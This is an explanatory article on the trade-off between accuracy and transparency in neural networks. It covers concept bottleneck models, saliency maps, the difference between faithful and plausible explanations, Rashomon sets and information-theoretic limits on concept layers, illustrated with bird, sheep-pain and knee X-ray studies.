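# The trade-off between accuracy and transparency in interpretable neural network layers and saliency maps

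## Two ways to explain a neural network's output

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to those answers. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network uses to distinguish a sparrow from a finch, and a person reading the parameters will not find them there.

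Researchers who want to explain a particular output ("this photograph shows a sparrow") mostly use one of two methods. They can build an interpretable layer, whose values a person can read, into the network. Or they can leave the network as it is and compute a saliency map, which scores how much each pixel, image patch or word contributed to the output. An interpretable layer can make the network less accurate. A saliency map doesn't affect accuracy, but it may misdescribe what the network computed. Researchers have argued for years about how large these risks are and whether anyone has to choose between them.

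### From a photograph to a class score

To a computer, a photograph of a bird is a list of numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 30,000 in all. The network has to turn those numbers into a label.

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function (a common choice replaces every negative number with zero). The results, called hidden values, become the input to the next layer. Later layers of an image network tend to respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects, but designers don't assign these meanings, and a single hidden value seldom has one clear meaning.

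The last layer produces one number for each possible answer, the class score. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(class) = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

With three species and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss, which for classification is usually cross-entropy. When each picture has one correct label, cross-entropy reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class (*On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets*, 2024). If the bird belongs to the first species, the loss is 0.41. If it belongs to the third, the loss is 2.41. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss,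 makes those changes, and repeats the process over many batches of pictures.

Designers then measure accuracy on pictures not used in training, since a network could score perfectly on its training pictures by memorising them. The accuracy lost by adding an interpretable layer is how far the network scores below an unconstrained network trained with the same data and computing power.

### From a sentence to the next word

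Text goes through much the same process. Suppose the input is "The bird with the curved beak is a". The program first cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer adds to the numbers at every position. An attention block adds information from that position and the ones before it, so the numbers for "beak" can include information from "curved". A feed-forward block then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

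After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden values at the final position by a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, averaged over all positions. No one has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

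Neither loss contains a term for whether people can understand the hidden values. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) consider this the root of the difficulty in explaining a finished model, because people are looking for a structure that training did nothing to encourage.

### A layer that people can read

The most direct remedy is to add the missing term to the loss. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this for a bird classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), using 11,788 photographs of 200 species labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They resized one layer of an image network to 112 units, one per attribute, and trained each unit to match its attribute's label. A single further layer computed the species from only those 112 units' outputs. The 112-unit layer is called a concept bottleneck,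 and the number it gives for one attribute of one photograph is a concept score.

A birder who doubts the answer can read the concept scores to see which attributes led to it, and she can also change them. If the score for "curved beak" is high but the beak is plainly straight, she can overwrite that score and the last layer recomputes the species. This ability to change the output separates an interpretable layer from an explanation that only describes the network. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction, counting a method as built-in if its readable components are part of the computation, so that modifying them alters the output.

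The bottleneck's effect on accuracy depends on the task and the training method. Koh and colleagues' standard network misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs of birds. With the bottleneck, the error rose to 19.9% when they trained the concepts and the species together, and to 24.0% when they trained the two halves independently. When they graded arthritis from knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck, the jointly trained version did slightly better than the standard network. The approach also requires somebody to choose the concepts and label the training data with them, and a concept score may carry more information than its name suggests.

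### A map computed afterwards

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, computed from a finished model that was not built or trained to provide one. For text, Ferrando and colleagues describe two basic methods. The first removes a token and records how far the probability of the output falls. The second calculates the gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each input number. Both also work on pixels. For the standard bird network, either method produces a heat map over the photograph that ideally highlights the beak and wings.

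A saliency map is attractive because it needs no concept labels or retraining. It also leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so the error stays at 17.5%.

However, the network's training did nothing to make the map correct. Madsen and colleagues point out that a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a person usually wants to know what would happen if the beak were missing. In a nonlinear function, these effects can differ widely. Removing the beak by covering it with a grey square may produce an image unlike anything in the training data, so the drop in the score may be due more to the square than to the missing beak.

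Even a correct saliency map shows only where in a picture the evidence lies, not what the network did with it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a picture of a husky with two maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look nearly the same.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

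Madsen and colleagues make faithfulness testable by setting two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of an intervention on the model. If a map gives the beak a score of 3, removing the beak should lower the class score by about 3. The second, validity, requires the intervention to be of a kind that appeared in the model's training, which rules out the grey square unless the training pictures had grey squares in them.

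Birds happen to supply a good case of each property without the other.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a trained image network and a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. They progressively replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, from the output end back to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient that discards negative values along the way, produced a map that did not change and still traced the bird after randomisation had wiped out everything the network had learned. The map is plausible because it picks out the bird, but it cannot be faithful to what the network learned. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggest that such maps fool people because gradient methods naturally emphasise edges, which also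 draw the human eye. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's late layers, did change when the parameters did, however.

The Waterbirds dataset provides the opposite case. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a later study that uses the same data. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, as one would expect if it had learned to classify the background.

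A faithful map of such a network should therefore highlight the water, although this would look wrong to a birder because water is not part of a bird. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports Grad-CAM maps for a standard network on this task, and they highlight the background for both correct and incorrect predictions. The maps are consistent with the drop in accuracy, which is decent evidence that they are faithful in this respect, but this does not test every score in them.

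Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but models rely on backgrounds in other datasets too. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found Grad-CAM maps that highlight twigs and branches for birds, and water for ships. However, saliency maps can fail to show real differences between models. In the same study, the share of saliency on the object was similar across models that differed greatly in how they responded to noise on the object or its background.

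Asking people which maps look best therefore does not test faithfulness, since they would choose the junco map over the water map. Jacovi and Goldberg add that testing whether explanations help people at their work does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and get better results, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's computation. In their view, the worst combination is a plausible but unfaithful explanation in a setting such as a courtroom, where a judge may mistake it for the actual reason the model predicted that someone would reoffend.

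Jacovi and Goldberg hold built-in explanations to the same standard as post-hoc ones, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified. They also think a perfectly faithful explanation is probably unattainable, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Faithfulness remains hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have only indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

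### The dispute over the trade-off

For models that use concepts, Koh and colleagues trace the belief that transparency reduces accuracy to systems from around 2009 that recognised faces and animals from named attributes. Neural networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon outperformed these systems. For language tasks, Gao and colleagues recall that transparent models were for a long time simple ones, such as linear regression, which were too weak for complex tasks.

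In *Grad-CAM* (2017), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues accepted that there is typically a trade-off between accuracy and transparency, and offered their method as a way around it. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), also produced heat maps, but it worked only on networks with a particular simple ending, so its users had to rebuild and retrain most networks first. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this raised the error of one well-known network from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM uses gradients to produce a similar map from the original network, so it loses no accuracy. Whether it avoids the trade-off altogether depends on how faithful the maps are to the network's actual computation.

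Rudin called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The claim is strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as age and number of prior arrests, where simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. For images, Rudin made a more modest case, citing bird classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with learned examples and are roughly as accurate as the networks they were built from. Rudin objected more sweepingly to post-hoc explanations, writing that "Explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Jacovi and Goldberg make almost the same observation, that an explanation approximates the model and therefore loses information, but conclude only that one should measure the loss. The difference matters most for high-stakes decisions. For certain of these, Rudin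 proposed a rule against deploying an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving Explanations* (2026) both describe the trade-off as still under debate. According to the second, the debate is hard to settle partly because there is no objective measure of interpretability to compare with accuracy. Most recently, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs challenged the trade-off by building a concept layer into language models of many sizes. They report a small drop in performance that stays the same as the models get larger.

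Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a meaningful loss of accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues treated CAM's three extra percentage points of error as a sacrifice worth avoiding. Koh and colleagues called the accuracy of their best bottleneck model for classifying birds comparable to that of the standard network, although it was 2.4 points lower.

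## Why a constraint on a layer can cost accuracy

Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck added at least 2.4 percentage points of error when classifying birds, but none when grading knee X-rays. An interpretable layer can lower accuracy in four ways: it can rule out functions the network needs, discard information about the answer, require the parameters to be trained partly for a second goal, or use up computing power. These causes often occur together, but they have different remedies.

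### Fewer functions to choose from

Each setting of a network's parameters gives one function from inputs to outputs. If a constraint only removes functions from the set the network can express, the best remaining function can't be better than the best one in the full set. It will be worse if the constraint removes all of the best ones.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives an example from criminal justice. A linear model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds the results, so its predicted risk of reoffending must change by the same amount with every year of age. Rudin expects the real risk to fall with age and then level off, which no fixed weight can reproduce. A generalised additive model (GAM) can fit this pattern because it adds together a separate curve for each variable, and each curve can take any shape. A person can still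 read the model by looking at the curves.

The last layer of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck was also linear. Suppose birds of one species have either a curved beak or white wings but never both, birds of another have both or neither, and the four combinations are equally common. Correct scores for the two concepts are enough to identify the species, since a bird with exactly one of the features always belongs to the first. But a linear layer takes a weighted sum of the scores, which can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75% of the birds. A small network in its place could classify all four correctly, but the step from concepts to species would be harder to read.

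### Information lost at the layer

A better last layer is no help if the concept scores lack the necessary information. Call the photograph X, its species Y and its concept scores C. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Because the network computes C from X alone, the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X)

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use the same inequality to limit what any estimate can recover from data. The inequality holds for every layer of every network, so it is not an argument against readable layers in particular. But an ordinary layer can keep any information that helps predict the species, whereas a concept layer is supposed to keep only what its concept names describe. That is often too little because, as Almudévar,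 Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the concepts in real tasks usually don't determine the label completely.

Suppose there are 200 equally common species but only 150 distinct concept vectors, because some species have the same listed attributes. A predictor that receives just the vector can name only one species for each vector, so it can identify at most 150 of the 200 species correctly, or 75%. For example, if 100 species have unique vectors and the other 100 share 50 vectors in pairs, the predictor can get the first 100 right and half of the rest. More training data or a larger last layer would not raise this limit. The concept layer already has enough units to give each species its own vector, since 112 yes-or-no attributes allow 2^112 combinations. Designers can raise the limit by adding an attribute that separates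 the paired species. Graded scores can also exceed it by differing slightly between two species with the same attributes, but the scores then encode information that the attribute names don't describe.

Often nobody can list the vectors in this way. Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate from the amount of information alone. For M equally common classes, the standard form in Scarlett and Cevher's guide, measured in bits, is:

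P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(Y;C) + 1) / log₂ M

The term log₂ M is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the input, which is 7.64 bits for 200 species. If the concept layer keeps half of those bits, any predictor that relies only on its output will be wrong at least 37% of the time.

The bound is weak when the layer loses only a little. With the 50 shared pairs, the vectors keep 7.14 of the 7.64 bits, and the formula gives a negative number, which is no limit at all. *Shannon observables* (2025) uses a sharper form, in which the error probability p has to satisfy:

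h(p) + p log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(Y|C)

Here h(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the species that remains once C is known, which is half a bit in this case. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 3.6% on the error, far below the true minimum of 25%. The bound is low because it has to hold for every way of distributing that half bit, including one where C nearly always identifies the species but occasionally gives no information about which of the 200 it is, so counting the vectors is better when that is possible.

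### A second loss

When designers train concepts and labels together, the training program minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

Take a network with a single parameter w, a label loss of (w − 1)² and a concept loss of w². The label loss alone is lowest at w = 1, where it is zero. Adding the concept loss with weight λ = 1 moves the minimum to w = 0.5, where the label loss is 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the minimum is at about w = 0.91 and the label loss is only 0.008, but the concept loss rises from 0.25 to 0.83.

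A real network has millions of parameters, and some settings may be good for both losses, in which case adding the second loss doesn't reduce accuracy. Training the two halves separately avoids the conflict, but the concept scores are then no longer trained to be useful for the final answer. This may be why Koh and colleagues' bird classifier made more errors when they trained its halves separately than when they trained them together.

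### Computing power spent on the structure

In a fair comparison, both networks get the same computing power, so whatever the readable structure uses can't be used for anything else. If the structure makes each training step take 25% longer, the network gets 20% fewer steps in the same time.

Garouani and colleagues built logical rules into a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Training for 100 passes through the data took 69 seconds with the rules and 42 without. Accuracy rose slightly with the rules, from 85.52% to 85.85%, but in 42 seconds that network would have completed only about 61 passes. The extra time hardly matters on a problem this small, but for a large language model, whose loss keeps falling with more training, the extra computing power can be the main drawback.

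### Eight numbers for a sheep's pain

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, measured the loss of accuracy in a setting where some of these causes can be separated. They trained networks to grade pain from 484 photographs of sheep's faces, of which 334 show no pain, 126 moderate pain and 24 severe pain. Their bottleneck network scores eight states from a clinical scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and computes the pain level as a weighted sum of the eight scores.

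A network that answered "no pain" every time would be right for 69% of these photographs. The study therefore relies mainly on Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the predictions would match the labels if the predictions were randomly shuffled. For the constant answer, observed and chance agreement are both 69%, so kappa is 0. A perfect network has a kappa of 1. The bottleneck's accuracy of 80.4% corresponds to a kappa of 0.524, because its chance agreement is about 59%.

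Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán divided the photographs into five parts, or folds, and tested on each one after training on the other four. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the folds.

| Network | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no explanation | 0.609 ± 0.046 | 83.1% |
| Network with clinical phrases and a path around them | 0.578 ± 0.084 | 81.4% |
| Concept bottleneck, eight scores | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 80.4% |
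| The same bottleneck without the concept loss | 0.528 ± 0.104 | 79.1% |

The bottleneck scores 0.085 lower than the plain network and 0.054 lower than the network with clinical phrases. These gaps are about one standard deviation, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán don't claim that any single difference is significant. Each fold has only about five photographs of severe pain, so large swings between folds are unsurprising.

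The network with clinical phrases relied on its direct path from the image and barely used the phrases. Removing a phrase changed the score of the predicted class by about 0.0001, when such scores typically lie between 1 and 10. The phrases therefore did not explain the network's predictions, even though it might look like the best compromise between accuracy and transparency.

The bottleneck's lower kappa seems to come from the narrowness of the layer, the simple weighted sum that follows it, or both, and the experiment does not separate the two. Network size does not explain the difference, since the three main designs have between 11.2 and 11.5 million trainable parameters. The second loss, which trains the layer's eight numbers to match their clinical names, seems to explain almost none of it. Removing that loss reduced the accuracy of the concept scores from 80.1% to 10.9% but barely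 changed the kappa for predicting pain.

The constraint may also lower kappa by more than 0.085. The bottleneck network mixes information between the regions of the face before it scores them, so its "eye" score partly reflects the ears and nose. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed the mixing, concept accuracy rose to 91.1% but kappa fell to 0.446. That is 0.163 below the plain network, which doesn't mix regions in this way either.

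### Many good models

A constraint may remove many functions and still leave one that is as good as the best. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that a dataset often admits many different models with nearly the same error, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a given class that satisfies:

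training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss in the class + θ

where θ is a small tolerance. If this set is large, they argue, it probably contains a simple model.

They illustrate this with a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best. If the simple models are a random sample from the class, a sample of 526 has a better than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 for the same chance.

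In practice, simple models are not a random sample of the model class, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. Their more realistic theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that the loss changes smoothly between neighbouring models. If the simple models are all clustered in one part of the class, a large Rashomon set may contain none of them. Even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find, as Rudin had already cautioned in 2018. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first as a quick test. If the methods all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

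Noise is a major reason large Rashomon sets exist. When two people with identical records can have different outcomes, a complex model tends to fit chance patterns in its training data and do worse on new data. The analyst then has to use simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, reports proofs of the link between noise and large Rashomon sets in specific cases.

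For the same reason, a correct constraint can raise accuracy by ruling out some accidental fits. When Garouani and colleagues trained their census network on only 30% of the data, built-in rules raised its accuracy from 83.62% to 85.07%. The rules also raised accuracy from 91.62% to 93.04% on a task of finding boundaries in DNA sequences with little training data. With plenty of data, the gains were about 0.3 percentage points. Wrong rules lowered accuracy from 85.52% to 84.13% on the census task and from 94.37% to 92.42% on the DNA task. The rest of the network was as opaque as before, so these results are better evidence for the benefits of constraints in general than for those of transparency.

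### The record on tables of data

In 2001 Breiman described a conflict between simplicity and accuracy, which he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025) thinks Breiman saw this conflict because he considered only linear models and the decision trees that his own program, CART, could produce. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and CART chooses the questions by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best tree overall. Modern programs can find accurate small trees within minutes.

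Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, objected to Breiman's claim at the time. Hoadley's scorecard, which adds up points for a borrower's characteristics, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman considered this an exception. Rudin, who worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from 2007 onwards, also found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. Engineers could read the simple model and point out problems in the data, which led to better predictions.

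More systematic comparisons show little or no loss of accuracy. Garouani and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from drug research. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, beat the best transparent method by less than 5 percentage points on average, though even that gap could matter to someone choosing which compounds to test. Garouani and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability in public policy tasks. That study measured explainability partly by whether people could anticipate a model's output. The supposedly transparent models were not inherently more explainable, so this finding is not quite the one Rudin argues for.

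### Images and text

Rudin doesn't apply the argument about noise to images, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, while a defendant's record leaves their future uncertain. Rudin calls image problems like this non-noisy and accepts that very complex networks dominate them.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, makes a separate argument for images. Networks like the bird classifiers that Rudin cited in 2018, and others that keep concepts in separate units, had matched the accuracy of their unconstrained counterparts, so the Rashomon sets of those tasks do contain interpretable models. This is good evidence about those networks, but weaker evidence that the same will hold on a new task.

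The condition that good models have simple neighbours is also much harder to meet when the inputs are pixels. Nobody has a bird classifier simple enough to write out in a few lines. A concept bottleneck model is simple only after the concept layer, and the part before it is still a large opaque network. Whether such a model can be in the Rashomon set depends on the concepts. If 200 species have only 150 distinct descriptions among them, a model that predicts species from those descriptions alone cannot exceed 75% accuracy, however many good unconstrained models there are.

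Results for images vary a lot. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven concept-based designs with a standard network. On the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, the standard network reached 91.9% accuracy and the concept models between 63.9% and 76.1%. On a collection of animal photographs, the standard network reached 89.3% and the concept models between 83.6% and 88.4%. The gap on birds is many times the 2.4 points that Koh and colleagues found, so how researchers train and compare the models evidently matters as much as the concepts do.

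Galliamov and colleagues also added a penalty on the information that concept scores carry about the photograph. On a third collection, this extra constraint raised one bottleneck's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the standard network's 86.6%. It also raised the accuracy of most of the bird models, but on the animal photographs it lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it.

Some image tasks are also noisy. Radiologists often disagree about arthritis grades, and Koh and colleagues' bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays. This fits Rudin's account, though one medical task is weak evidence.

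Text is harder to classify as noisy or non-noisy. Rudin counts language among the non-noisy problems, although even a perfect model could not be sure which word follows "The bird with the curved beak is a". Large networks nevertheless predict text far better than simple models do. Noise favours simple models mainly when data are so scarce that complex models overfit, and language models train on enormous amounts of text. The success of scorecards and small trees is therefore little reason to expect that a language model can have a readable layer without losing accuracy.

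## Concept and prototype layers in image classifiers

Most concept bottlenecks for images have the same three parts. The first is the backbone, an ordinary image network without its last layer, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers h, called features. ResNet-50, a common backbone, produces 2,048 of them. The second is a concept layer, which computes the concept scores c from the features, and the third is a label layer, which computes one score s for each class from the concept scores. In the simplest version both layers are linear:

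c = A h

s = W c

A has one row for each concept, and W has one row for each class. Both layers usually also add a constant to each result. A person can read c and W but not h, so she can follow the step from "curved beak" to the species but can't see how the network found a curved beak in the pixels.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Koh and colleagues write the network as f(g(x)), where g computes the concept scores from the photograph x and f computes the label from those scores. Joint training adjusts f and g together to minimise the label loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses. A standard network has λ = 0. For birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, which gave the best species accuracy among the settings that kept the concept scores accurate.

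In independent training, g learns to match the concept labels while f learns to predict the species from the correct labels, so f receives no wrong or uncertain concept scores until the network is in use. Sequential training finishes g first and then trains f on the scores that g produces, so f can rely less on concepts that g often gets wrong.

Sequential training gave a label error of 24.3% on the bird photographs, about the same as the 24.0% from independent training, so letting f adapt to g's errors evidently didn't help. Joint training, in which the label loss can also change g, lowered the label error by about four percentage points. The error on the concepts themselves stayed between 3.1% and 3.4% in all three versions.

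Koh and colleagues also trained a network with a concept loss but no bottleneck, so that the species prediction could use all the features. Its error was 16.2%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Learning the concepts therefore helped, and the loss of accuracy came from forcing the prediction through 112 scores. But correcting a concept in this network doesn't change the species prediction, which doesn't depend on the concept scores.

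### Reading a prediction and correcting it

With a linear label layer, a concept's contribution to a class score is its weight multiplied by its concept score. Suppose a network has to distinguish a curlew, whose long beak curves downwards, from a godwit, whose beak is nearly straight. Suppose also that a concept score of 0 is the average over the training photographs.

| Concept | Score | Weight for curlew | Contribution | Weight for godwit | Contribution |
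|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved beak | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Brown back | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black tail | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Class score | | | 2.7 | | −1.5 |

Softmax turns these class scores into a 98.5% probability of a curlew. A birder who can see that the beak is straight replaces the 2.0 with −1.0. The curlew's score falls to −0.3, the godwit's rises to 0.9, and the probability of a godwit becomes 77%.

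The value that replaces a raw concept score is somewhat arbitrary, because no fixed score means "absent". Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training scores for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe an ImageNet classifier that labelled a photograph of a strainer "poke bonnet", largely because the concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70. Setting that score to 0 changed the label to "strainer". They also changed ten of the 4.5 million weights in the label layer after inspecting a handful of errors. This corrected 38 predictions on the 50,000 validation pictures and made 17 correct ones wrong. The overall gain was tiny, but nobody could have made it by reading an ordinary network's weights.

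Koh and colleagues tested corrections on a larger scale by replacing concept scores with the true values. For knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Independently trained networks gained the most once all the concepts were corrected, because their label layers had learned from true values. A jointly trained knee network with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse after the corrections, because its label layer had learned from scores that no longer matched the named concepts. A network tuned for the best accuracy without corrections can therefore be a poor choice for someone who intends to make them.

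The bird results are probably optimistic. They assume that a birder never makes a mistake and that every bird of a species has the same attributes, so each correction reveals what is typical of the correct species.

### Concepts from a language model

Labelling thousands of photographs with 112 attributes is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the human annotators with two existing models. They used the language model GPT-3 to list each class's identifying features, the things usually found near it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to the class names. They scored how well each picture matched the remaining concepts with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its matching text. They then trained the concept layer to imitate CLIP's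 scores.

Such lists are cheap to produce. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) estimates that 500 GPT-3 sentences per class cost about 20 cents, or $40 for 200 bird species.

Oikarinen and colleagues' bird classifier, with a ResNet-18 backbone and 211 concepts, reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the standard network. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 backbone and 4,505 concepts, their classifier reached 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Part of the ImageNet gap comes from limiting the label layer to 25 to 35 concepts for each class, which keeps explanations short. A standard network with the same limit on its last layer reached 74.4%.

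The saving leaves it uncertain whether the names are right. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an object detector to label training pictures, but checked each picture only for the concepts listed for its class. Training treated all other concepts as absent. When people checked a sample of these other concepts that had high scores, they found 72.9% of them in the picture. The lists are also unstable. Five lists that the same language model wrote for the same 100 classes had an average overlap of 0.48, where 1 means identical.

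The labelling method also makes Shi and colleagues' test of corrections harder to interpret. They raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each ImageNet test picture, and accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. Shuffling the labels between concepts removed the gain, so the gain depended on the match between scores and concept names. But if the detector labelled the test pictures the same way as the training pictures, the corrections also contained a strong hint about the class.

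### Bottlenecks fitted after training

Retraining a large backbone is another expense, and Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided it by leaving the backbone as it was. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without, and found the direction v in the space of features that best separates the two groups. The concept score measures how far a new picture's features point in that direction:

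score = (h · v) / (v · v)

Only the label layer needs training on the actual task, and the concept pictures can come from a different dataset. A newer method, *Concepts from Representations* (2026), reverses the order by extracting concepts from the backbone's features and then using a multimodal language model to name them.

A bottleneck's accuracy depends heavily on whether its concepts suit the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a bottleneck of 170 general concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, while the original network reached 70.1%. For telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, a bottleneck of eight concepts that dermatologists use nearly matched the original network. It ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original. In both cases, the bottleneck is a second classifier built on the original network's features.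 It can give a different answer from the original and does not explain the original's predictions.

Making both layers linear also creates a mathematical problem. The class scores are W A h, and WA is a single matrix. If A has at least as many independent rows as there are features, W can undo A and reproduce any linear classifier of the features, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* by replacing the concept names with random strings of letters. A linear bottleneck still classified over 85% of pictures correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

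Making the concept layer nonlinear stops the two layers from collapsing into one. Replacing the concept names with random strings then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, so the names clearly matter more in this version. The model still classified more than half of the images correctly with random strings, so some information leaks through the concept scores whatever the names are.

### Side channels

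If the named concepts are insufficient, designers can add a side channel of unnamed units. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the bottleneck, then freeze it and add a second linear path R directly from the features:

s = W c + R h

This raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100, close to the original model's 70.1%, and from 58.8% to 61.0% on birds, where the original had 61.2%. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports that side channels improve accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, with little effect on how well the network predicts the concepts.

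But the class score now includes a term that people cannot interpret. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might carry the same concept a person is trying to correct. If R h also encodes the curved beak, changing the named score leaves the evidence in R h unchanged. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that adding a side channel to a post-hoc bottleneck slightly improved its accuracy but did not make corrections more effective.

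Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a way to measure how much a network's answers depend on its side channel. They run the network normally, then again with the side channel's output replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which both runs give the same answer. A score of 60% means the side channel changes the answer for 40% of images. With 1,000 test images, the inequality they use for the margin of error gives about 4.3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Their worked example gives 2 points, which is too narrow.

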